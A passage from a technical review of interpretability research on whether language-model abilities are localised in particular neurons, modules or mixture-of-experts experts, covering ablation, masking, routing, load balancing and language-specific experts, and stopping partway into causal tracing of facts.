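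Other researchers divide arithmetic neurons differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that several models have separate groups of neurons for different digit positions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises an older account, in which a model relies on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. These descriptions may partly overlap, since a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 2 fits all three.

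Naganna and colleagues asked whether models use the same neurons for "3+4=", for a word problem and for a line of Python. In three Llama 3 models, they ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a small set common to all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions. The successful run had already computed the answer, so the copying may largely have transferred it. Even so, the corrections show that later layers read the answer from the same neurons in every format.

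This may explain why Armstrong and colleagues' code neurons mattered for GSM8K. If Python and word problems share neurons for arithmetic, a search for neurons active on code could find some of those shared neurons. Nobody has checked whether the two sets contain the same neurons, and the 15 percent overlap between Huang and colleagues' lists for mathematics and code suggests the answer depends on the selection method.

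### Which abilities are easiest to locate?

Most studies start from an ability the researchers named in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. For ten million texts, they recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting network into groups of up to 128. They then tested on new texts whether switching off a group changed the prediction, and whether the prediction stayed the same when they kept the group and switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers.

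One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers switched off all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, and the predictions stayed largely the same. The ten were these six and four others that rank among the most influential neurons on more than a fifth of all texts. Switching off all six changed most predictions drastically, but switching off any one of them made almost no difference, so a search that tests one neuron at a time could miss the whole group.

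A group passed these tests in at least one layer for 10.3 percent of the new texts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. Common phrases accounted for 31 percent of these texts, the suppression of particular tokens for 20 percent, formatting for 19 percent and grammar for 15 percent. Topics and "retrieval and computation", which includes arithmetic, accounted for only about 3 percent each. A language model assigned these labels, so the proportions are approximate. The topic groups were often narrow, covering vocabulary from areas such as football or abstract algebra. This fits the possibility that Armstrong and colleagues' broad subject groups contain smaller specialities.

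Grammar also stands out in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), where switching off 1.1 percent of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41 percent of cases. A change of category is not always an error, since many sentences can continue with either a noun or an adjective.

So far, languages and code are the abilities that researchers can remove with the least damage to other abilities. Addition and narrow rules of grammar or formatting can depend on far fewer neurons, but the experiments on them seldom measure the damage to unrelated abilities. Broad academic subjects are much harder to separate, and the methods for locating single facts give inconsistent results when the wording changes.

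Shilov and colleagues suggest that setting neurons aside for one function uses up capacity, but is worthwhile when a model needs the function often and has to get it exactly right. They did not test this, and they note that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily. Their explanation could cover closing a bracket or choosing a word after "an". These rules apply to text on every subject, so Armstrong and colleagues' explanation does not cover them. Differences between tokens alone also make the addition neurons hard to explain, since the same few neurons serve questions about "August", "Friday" and "13:00".

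## Does ordinary training group neurons into modules?

A model is implicitly modular only if its neurons form groups by function that reflect how the model works, and each group matters more for its own function than for others. Picking the 100 neurons most closely tied to French from anywhere in a model is not enough by itself to show this, because the researcher chose the grouping.

Testing the last part takes two ablations. Switching off group A should harm function A and spare function B, and switching off group B should do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. One ablation isn't enough because function A may just be more fragile, in which case damage anywhere in the model would harm it first.

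### Learning a mask for each function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among individual weights. They trained a small network on a task with several parts, froze its weights, and then learned which weights each part needs. To do this, they multiplied every weight by a mask value of 0 or 1:

masked weight = weight × mask value

There are far too many combinations of zeros and ones to try them all. Instead, each weight gets a probability of being kept, which starts at 0.9. The procedure repeatedly draws random masks from these probabilities, measures the loss on one part of the task, such as addition, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce

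loss on addition + penalty for keeping weights

The penalty lowers the probability of keeping weights that addition doesn't need. At the end, the weights with a probability above one half form the subnetwork for addition. The mask can only keep or remove a weight, because rescaling weights could teach the network something new. Inverting the mask removes the subnetwork and shows what the rest of the network can still do.

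In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

A second experiment tested whether networks would learn addition once and reuse it. They had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned addition separately for each sum, and the two masks had few weights in common. Removing the weights for the first sum from a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, left it with 2 percent accuracy on the first sum and 100 percent on the second. The figures for a feed-forward network were 20 and 94 percent.

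Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights would have to both route the numbers to a common adder and transform them. Separate weights do not imply different functions. For example, a model's separate French and Chinese neurons could perform the same computation.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied learned masks to the parts of a single task. In one experiment, a network was given four images and had to find the odd one out. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it. They trained one mask for "inside" and another for "touching", then inverted each mask to see whether the network lost only the matching part. They did the same with grammar, where the two parts were the number of the subject and the number of its verb.

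The results were mixed. In ResNet50, an image network, the ablations gave statistically clear results for three of six parts. In one model, contact between shapes was separable but the number of shapes was not. In BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, the results were clear for three of four parts. Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more consistent in the language model, but not in the image network.

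Lepori and colleagues also trained masks on networks with random weights. The resulting subnetworks could still perform one part of the task and not the other, so a mask can create an ability by selecting from random weights. Ablation distinguished these networks from trained ones. Without the subnetwork, the random ResNet50 fell to chance on both parts, and the random BERT-Small often lost the part that the subnetwork could not perform.

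This control slightly favored the trained networks. For each part in those networks, the researchers tried 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one that gave the clearest separation under ablation on validation data. They reused those settings for the random networks rather than repeating the search.

### Regrouping neurons without changing the model

Zhang and colleagues carried out the most detailed early study of transformers. They tested neurons on 576 narrow abilities, which they call sub-functions, each a yes-or-no question about a text. Of these, 529 concerned the meaning of a word with several senses, 39 concerned factual relations, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment or grammar. For each text, they took a neuron's highest activation on any token, then used average precision to score how well these values separated the two answers, as Kojima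 and colleagues later did for languages. They counted reliably low activations as well as high ones, so a useless neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

To find groups, they used T5, an older model from Google in which every neuron is computed for every token. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum, so its terms can go in any order:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + a₄v₄ = (a₁v₁ + a₃v₃) + (a₂v₂ + a₄v₄)

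Dividing a layer's neurons into 16 groups this way changes neither the parameters nor the output. Zhang and colleagues chose the groups with an existing method that uses correlations between neurons and does not use the 576 sub-functions. They call the groups experts, by analogy with mixture-of-experts models. They also studied a model trained as a mixture of experts.

For each sub-function, they marked the top-scoring 1 percent of neurons in a layer and counted how many fell into each group. They called a group functional if it held significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance. The table gives the percentage of functional groups.

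| Type of function | T5, groups from correlations | T5, random groups | Untrained T5, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 33.8 | 25.2 | 1.6 |
| Facts | 21.4 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Tasks | 12.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A quarter of the random groups passed the test for word meaning, because the same neurons often score well on many word senses and a few such neurons can make any group look specialised. With random groups as the baseline, the evidence for modules is weak for word meaning and much stronger for facts and tasks.

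Even in functional groups, most neurons are not top-scoring for the group's function. In T5, the top-scoring 1 percent of neurons for a task were about 3.3 times as common in that task's functional groups as they would be if spread evenly, so they made up about 3 in every 100 neurons there.

Some neurons also served several types of function. The top neurons for two sub-functions overlapped more when both were of the same type, but the top neurons for facts also overlapped with those for tasks much more than in an untrained model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not match the model's own.

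To test whether the groups matter, the researchers divided each layer into 96 groups and added random noise to neurons in the last four layers. Disturbing the 10 percent of these groups with the highest task scores, or about 3 percent of all groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 percent and left the model close to guessing. Once the disturbed share exceeded 6 percent, disturbing groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of neurons with the highest individual scores. Disturbing the groups also harmed performance on five tasks that the researchers had not used to choose them.

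They conclude that neurons in a group cooperate. But they compared the chosen groups with individual neurons, not with other groups of correlated neurons, so disturbing any such group might be unusually harmful. They also chose the groups for their scores on several tasks together. The experiment shows that the groups are necessary for tasks in general, but it is not a double dissociation.

Zhang and colleagues then trained T5 from scratch and saved it every 5,000 steps. For each saved version, they ranked the groups by their average score on each sub-function and the individual neurons by their own scores. The ranking of groups became nearly stable (a correlation of 0.9 between successive saved versions) after about 15 percent of training, while the ranking of neurons took about 75 percent. An average over many neurons is steadier than a single score, which could explain some of this gap.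 But averaging cannot explain all of it, because random groups settled more slowly than the groups formed from correlations. The researchers infer that training establishes a coarse division first and the roles of individual neurons later.

### Subnetworks for languages

Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, looked for modules among the attention heads of XLM-R, an older multilingual model. For each language, they repeatedly removed the least important 10 percent of heads until the model's performance fell to 95 percent of its original level. The remaining heads formed the language's subnetwork.

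They judged specialisation by the training data behind each prediction. A gradient gives the direction in which an example would change the parameters. If a training example and a test example push the parameters the same way, learning from the first should also help with the second:

influence = sum over training epochs of cos(training gradient, test gradient)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on 10,000 examples, 2,000 in each of five languages. For every test example, they counted how many of the 100 most helpful training examples were in the same language. If language made no difference, the count would be 20 on average.

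Using a language's subnetwork instead of the whole model raised this share by 1 to 8 points in most cases. The researchers tried three random sets of heads on German only, and these did not raise the share. But the specialisation was slight. On product reviews, the German subnetwork increased the share of German examples from 33 to 35 percent, but it increased the share of English examples more, from 17 to 24 percent. On another task, the German and Russian subnetworks overlapped completely with the English one.

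Some developers fine-tune a model on each language only within that language's subnetwork, hoping to make the model more modular. When Choenni and colleagues did this, the model recognised paraphrases with 78.4 percent accuracy, compared with 74.8 percent when they used the subnetworks after ordinary fine-tuning. But several subnetworks came to rely less on their own language, including the Korean one on this task and the Chinese, French and Spanish ones on reviews.

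Random subnetworks specialised far more when the researchers fine-tuned within them. For the one assigned to English, 97 percent of the most helpful examples were in English. But random subnetworks averaged only about 56 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task. Fine-tuning can therefore make almost any set of heads specialise, and in these experiments greater specialisation was associated with lower accuracy. The gains from the chosen subnetworks probably came from better sharing between languages.

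This method traces where a prediction was learned. It doesn't show whether removing the Korean heads would harm only Korean.

### Finding structure that the model does not use

There are 92,378 ways to split just 20 neurons into two groups of ten. A search through so many possibilities will usually find a split that fits the data well, even if that split doesn't reflect how the model works.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm that assigns every neuron in a Qwen2.5 model, and every text, to exactly one module. It looks for an assignment in which neurons are highly active on the texts in their own module and the modules have similar sizes. The resulting modules had recognisable themes, such as programming or creative writing, and were much more active on their own texts than on others. But the search maximised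 that difference, so finding it is weak evidence that ordinary training groups neurons into modules.

In a more independent test, a classifier predicted a text's category from only the average activation of each module. With 15 modules in the 7B model, it was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for modules from a standard clustering method. The category can therefore be decoded from the modules, but neither test involved switching a module off. The algorithm would also divide any model's neurons into groups, even if the model had no modules.

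Running the same search for modules on an untrained network shows how much structure the search can produce by itself. Random groups of the same size show how much structure would appear under any grouping. Neither control shows that the model uses the groups. To test that, researchers must ablate the groups and measure the effect, preferably on tasks that were not used to find them.

### A test on larger decoder models

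Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all of them decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Their 46 tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning, four areas that depend on different networks in the human brain.

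Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance as

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and influences the answer. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1 percent of the neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

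They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same area and 3.0 percent for tasks in different areas. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same area would share about 457 and two in different areas about 117. Shuffling the area labels 10,000 times showed that chance could not plausibly explain the difference, and a clustering method that did not use the labels largely recovered the four areas.

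While the model solved one task, the researchers then set the neurons for a *different* task to the activations those neurons would have had on the alternative problem. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percent.

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same area | Tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
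| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9 percent within areas and 2.5 percent across them. Formal reasoning strongly affects the within-area figure because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and supplies about two-thirds of the within-area pairs. Giving the four areas equal weight reduces that figure to 19.1 percent. The pattern holds in every area, and replacing activations with zero or with their average gave similar results. This amounts to a double dissociation, which Lepori and colleagues had already found on a smaller scale in BERT-Small.

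Tasks in the same area also resemble each other in ways unrelated to reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same prompt layout, and many of the formal tasks had numbers as answers. The researchers measured importance at the last token before the answer, where neurons that prepare a particular kind of answer are likely to matter. They did check that similarity of meaning between prompts could not account for all the overlap. They also tested GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other, so the prompts alone do not produce the full pattern.

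These results seem to conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who found no comparable separation between academic subjects, but the methods differ. Comparing two nearly identical problems cancels out most of what the model does with any English text and leaves the few neurons that distinguish the answers. Average activation, which Armstrong and colleagues used, includes all of that common processing. Han and colleagues' lists also cover only a small fraction of each model's neurons. They are good evidence that the most task-specific neurons form groups, but not that the whole model divides into four modules.

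### Modules that are not made of neurons

Two functions can be separate even if they use the same neurons. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and another on the difference. Switching off either neuron harms both functions. Changing both activations by the same amount alters the sum but not the difference, so it affects only the first function.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and scored the double dissociation between two of the tasks, with 0 meaning none. In one type of network, dividing the neurons by how much each contributed to the two tasks gave a score of 0.00, and a search for a better division gave only 0.08. Allowing combinations of neurons raised the score to 0.37 or 0.47, depending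 on which combinations the method permitted.

For language models, they looked for one set of combinations that captures grammar and another that captures meaning. They tested these by retrieval, checking whether sentences with similar values had the same grammatical template or the same meaning. This shows that grammar and meaning can be decoded separately, but not that either can be removed without harming the other. A search over combinations also has much more freedom than a search over lists of neurons, so controls on untrained networks matter more. If ablation confirmed the result in language models, failing to find separate neurons for a subject such as biology would no longer be good evidence that the model processes that subject together with everything else.

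## Do the experts of a mixture-of-experts model each have a function?

The neurons in a mixture-of-experts model are in groups, called experts, by design, but nobody assigns a function to each expert unless developers train the model to be modular. The router and the experts learn together, and researchers have to work out after training what each expert does.

### How the router chooses experts

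For each token, the router multiplies the hidden state h by a trained matrix W, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the K experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe the calculation in three steps:

s = W h

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the K chosen experts)

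output = sum of gᵢ Eᵢ(h) over the K chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and K is 2, the top two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the others contribute nothing. Several of the studies below examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. In each of its 48 layers, it has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token.

Because the scores are a linear function of the hidden state, tokens with similar hidden states go to similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick proved this in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) and confirmed it in five models. Tokens with very different hidden states can also go to the same experts.

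### Why load balancing works against specialisation

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then learn more than the others, which makes the router favour them even more. Uneven use also slows the model down when the experts run on different chips. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss to the training objective. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the standard form for N experts:

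balancing loss = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it.

Suppose a layer has two experts and uses one per token, and the router confidently sends all computer code to expert 1 and all literature to expert 2. In a batch with equal amounts of both, every f and P is 0.5, so the loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, its value when both experts are used equally. But training software splits each batch into micro-batches of a few texts, often from a single domain, and commonly calculates the loss for each one separately. In a micro-batch of code, f and P are 1 for expert 1 and 0 for expert 2, so the loss is 2, the worst possible value. The router can lower this loss only by sending code to both experts.

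Qiu and colleagues calculated f over the whole batch instead. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 48.1 to 54.3 percent and lowered average perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60. Experts also became more specialised by domain. With micro-batch balancing, no expert was chosen for more than 15 percent of the tokens in code or mathematics, whereas with whole-batch balancing, many were chosen for over 20 percent of the tokens in mathematics. In a smaller model, a random sample from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, worked almost as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from balancing over a mixture of domains rather than from counting more tokens.

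Wang and colleagues explain this mathematically by splitting each hidden state into a part shared by all tokens in the batch and a part that differs between tokens. The shared part adds an amount to each expert's score that is the same for every token, which pushes all tokens towards the same experts. In a simplified model, minimising the balancing loss makes these amounts nearly equal across experts, so the shared part no longer affects which experts are chosen. If every text in a small batch is about law, the shared part may include whatever marks a text as legal, and the router then learns not to use that information.

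Some newer models loosen the constraint. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances over the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 uses a method without a balancing loss. That method, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) also describes, adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score and lowers the bias when the expert receives too many tokens. Balance and specialisation can coexist in principle, as the example with code and literature shows. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves this more generally, on the grounds that balancing limits how much an expert is used but not what it learns.

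### Subjects, tokens or narrow tasks?

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes conflicting findings about what experts specialise in. Some researchers, including the developers of OLMoE, a fully open model, found experts that specialise in broad domains such as biology or code. Others, including the developers of OpenMoE and Mixtral, found that routing depends mainly on the token itself or on syntax. The findings may differ partly because they come from different models. OpenMoE used micro-batch balancing, which discourages specialisation by domain. Wang and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts show little specialisation because they began as copies of the same trained network.

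In newer models, the choice of experts depends on a token's context as well as its identity. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts for both occurrences in the first layer but increasingly different ones in later layers.

They also found patterns in expert use that are hard to explain by subject. They compared the experts used for 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. The choice of experts therefore depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which problem it solved. However, all the texts were mathematical, so this result does not rule out experts for mathematics as a whole.

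Herbst and colleagues argue that experts have narrow functions. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest and had a language model describe its function in one sentence. They then tested whether the description could be used to distinguish passages on which the expert was active from passages on which other experts in the layer were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine". They also found some experts for broader domains, including one for patents and legal documents.

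To test the descriptions, the researchers wrote sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular next word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. But OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts per token, so a place among the top eight may show little more than that the router chose the expert. They also did not switch the experts off, so the test cannot show whether the model depends on them.

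They also argue for narrow functions by comparing the words an expert promotes with those its layer promotes on average. In late layers, the difference was much larger when they sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 small groups than when they sorted it into 10 large ones. But merging small groups into larger ones can never increase this kind of difference, so part of the result follows from the measure.

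Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that each expert has many unrelated specialities. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features of all experts into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert for a single domain would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17 groups. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

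Their explanation is that unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering much. Balancing within small batches has a similar effect, because it spreads each subject over many experts.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages on which it had the most effect. This may identify an expert's strongest speciality but miss the other things it does. For example, an expert that closes LaTeX brackets could also process several unrelated kinds of text.

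### Which experts do languages share?

Languages give a clearer picture than subjects. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran translations of the same sentences through Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE. They averaged the router's probabilities over each sentence and compared the result with that for the English version:

divergence = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ)

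Here p and q are the average probabilities for the two languages, and m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if both languages use the experts equally and 1 if they share no experts. With two experts, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for English and 0.25 and 0.75 for Bengali would give a divergence of 0.19. The researchers also corrected for the router's choices becoming more concentrated in later layers.

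Divergence from English was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle, much like the three-stage pattern in models without experts. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In Phi-3.5-MoE it appeared only after the first two layers. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, it appeared only for languages the model could partly handle, such as French and Chinese.

The models also did worse in languages whose middle-layer routing differed more from that of English. The correlation between this difference and reading accuracy ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and from −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. Related languages tend to be routed alike, which explains a small part of the correlation.

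Bandarkar and colleagues then looked for specialised experts. For each expert, they took the share of tokens for which the router chose it in a particular language or subject, and subtracted its share in general English text. An expert chosen for 45 percent of tokens in mathematics and 10 percent in general text would score 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3, no expert in any of the four models was specialised both for a language other than English and for mathematics or medicine.

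This suggests that the models separate languages from subjects, but the threshold is strict. Only 22 of the 3,584 experts in Qwen3's 28 middle layers passed it for mathematics, and a list that short could easily share no experts with another short list by chance.

Steering provides causal evidence. The researchers used English text to identify experts for mathematics and medicine, then made the router favour them in the middle layers when the questions were in other languages. In most cases they raised an expert's score by half the standard deviation of all the experts' scores, and in the rest they forced the router to choose it. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in languages other than English.

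| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

Most gains were between 1 and 2 points, although Swahili mathematics in gpt-oss-20b improved by 9.6. Accuracy on the English mathematics problems fell slightly in all three models. The researchers tuned the threshold and the strength of steering for each model, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. But random interventions usually made performance worse, and so did steering in layers just outside the middle range. The results support the view that models perform worse in some languages partly because they make less use of experts they already have.

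### Switching off a language's experts

Chen and colleagues used ablation to test whether Qwen3-30B-A3B needs the experts it uses mainly for one language. For each of ten languages, they took the 15 experts that the router chose most often in a layer. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40 percent of the sum of the expert's selection rates across all ten. An expert chosen for 30 percent of Swahili tokens and 4 percent of tokens in each of the other nine languages would qualify, since 0.30 / 0.66 is 45 percent.

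They then prevented the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers. The router chose the next-best experts instead, so each token still went to eight. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems the model solved in each language when that language's exclusive experts were blocked.

| Experts unavailable | Swahili | Bengali | German | Spanish | Chinese | English |
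|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Early layers | 6.8 | 53.6 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| Middle layers | 48.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Late layers | 20.4 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 87.6 | 94.4 |

Blocking the early experts nearly eliminated the model's ability to solve problems in Swahili but barely affected its performance in Spanish. With them blocked, the model often misread the conditions of a problem, which suggests that these experts help it understand the language.

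Blocking the late experts mainly changed the language of the answers. The share of answers in the right language fell from 97.6 to 24.8 percent for Bengali and from 88.0 to 3.6 percent for French, yet the model solved slightly more of the French problems than before. Blocking the early experts in Bengali instead lowered accuracy by 31 points, while the share of answers in Bengali rose slightly. Understanding a question and choosing the language of the answer therefore depend at least partly on different experts.

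Blocking experts in the middle layers had little effect. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that those layers do not depend on the language. But they also found fewer exclusive experts there, so blocking them removed less of the model.

These experts are only partly specific to one language. Blocking Bengali's early experts lowered average accuracy in the other seven languages tested by only 2.7 points, but it lowered Swahili accuracy by 20.4 points. Blocking Swahili's early experts lowered Bengali accuracy by 12 points. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so these experts may process any kind of text that was rare in training. Rahmanisa and colleagues found similar overlaps between neurons for rare languages.

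Swahili and Bengali had more exclusive experts than languages with more training data, such as German, Spanish and French, but the model performed worse in them. Chen and colleagues suggest that rare languages make less use of the experts that other languages share. But as with language-specific neurons, the count depends on which languages are compared. German, Spanish and French can share an expert without any of them passing the 40 percent threshold, while Swahili and Bengali had no close relatives in the comparison. Arabic and Korean would make a fairer comparison with Swahili and Bengali, because they have more training data but also lack close relatives among the languages tested.

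A steering experiment supports the researchers' explanation, though mainly for one language. Making the router favour middle-layer experts associated with English raised accuracy on another mathematics test by an average of 1.9 points across six languages. Swahili gained 7.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the total improvement, while Japanese and German did not change. These results are for the steering strength that worked best.

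### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

An expert with several functions may still contain neurons that are more specialised than the expert as a whole. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in the experts of six models:

importance = √(sum over tokens of (g × a)²) × length of v

For a single token, this is the size of the activation a times the length of the output vector v, as in Zhao and colleagues' measure, multiplied by the expert's routing weight g. The routing weight is zero when the router does not choose the expert.

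The texts covered nine domains: computer code, plus chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as ordinary text and as multiple-choice questions. For each domain, the researchers twice selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer, using a separate set of texts each time. They also counted the neurons selected for only one domain, and called an expert enriched for that domain if it held significantly more of them than expected. All figures in the table except the correlation are percentages.

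| Model | Neuron overlap, same domain | Neuron overlap, different domains | Experts enriched for a domain | Domain's exclusive neurons in those experts | Correlation with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 83.1 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 83.0 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 83.4 | 0.57 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 83.3 | 0.65 |
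| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8 | 15.2 | 23.3 | 66.4 | 0.37 |
| OLMoE | 74.3 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 72.4 | 0.64 |

The lists of neurons selected using two sets of texts from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, compared with 15 to 24 percent for different domains. Random lists would overlap by about 6 percent. The router's choice of experts explains only part of this overlap. In Qwen3, lists from the same domain overlapped by 66 percent, while lists with the same number of neurons drawn at random from each expert would overlap by 38 percent.

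The last column shows that the router tends to choose an expert more often for domains for which that expert has unusually many neurons. But such an expert also contains neurons for other domains, so it can be used more for mathematics than for other subjects without being dedicated to mathematics. This helps explain why both camps found evidence for their view. Part of the correlation arises because the importance score includes how often the router chooses the expert. Correcting for this lowered the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.38.

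The domains also differ in format, not only in subject. Lists for the same subject or language in different formats shared only 35 percent of their neurons on average, so some neurons may respond to multiple-choice questions rather than to medicine or mathematics. Zhou and colleagues report that the models rely on a domain's top neurons, but overlap between lists cannot show whether removing one subject would spare the others.

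They also ranked the neurons and the experts by importance at each saved version of OLMoE and OpenMoE during pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The typical correlation between one version's ranking and the next was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts in OLMoE, and 0.84 and 0.92 in OpenMoE. The small changes added up, and between the first and last versions the correlation for neurons was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

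As with the groups in T5, averaging may explain part of the gap between experts and single neurons. But the neurons' ranks kept changing even when routing was nearly constant, and most of the change was within experts. The domains already had largely separate neuron lists after 20 billion tokens of training. Further training kept changing which neurons were on each list, while the lists stayed separate.

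Later training changed much less. Fine-tuning on example answers still altered the ranking of neurons. The rankings before and after it had a correlation of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. Training on preferences between answers then left the ranking almost unchanged.

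## Does knowing where an ability sits help to change it?

To correct a fact, delete private data or improve a model's Swahili, it seems sensible for a developer to find the responsible parameters and change only those. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which looks for the hidden states that carry a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable. The third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the first run:

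effect of the state = P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

If the three runs gave "Seattle" probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.35, the restored state would have an effect of 0.33, out of a possible 0.88.

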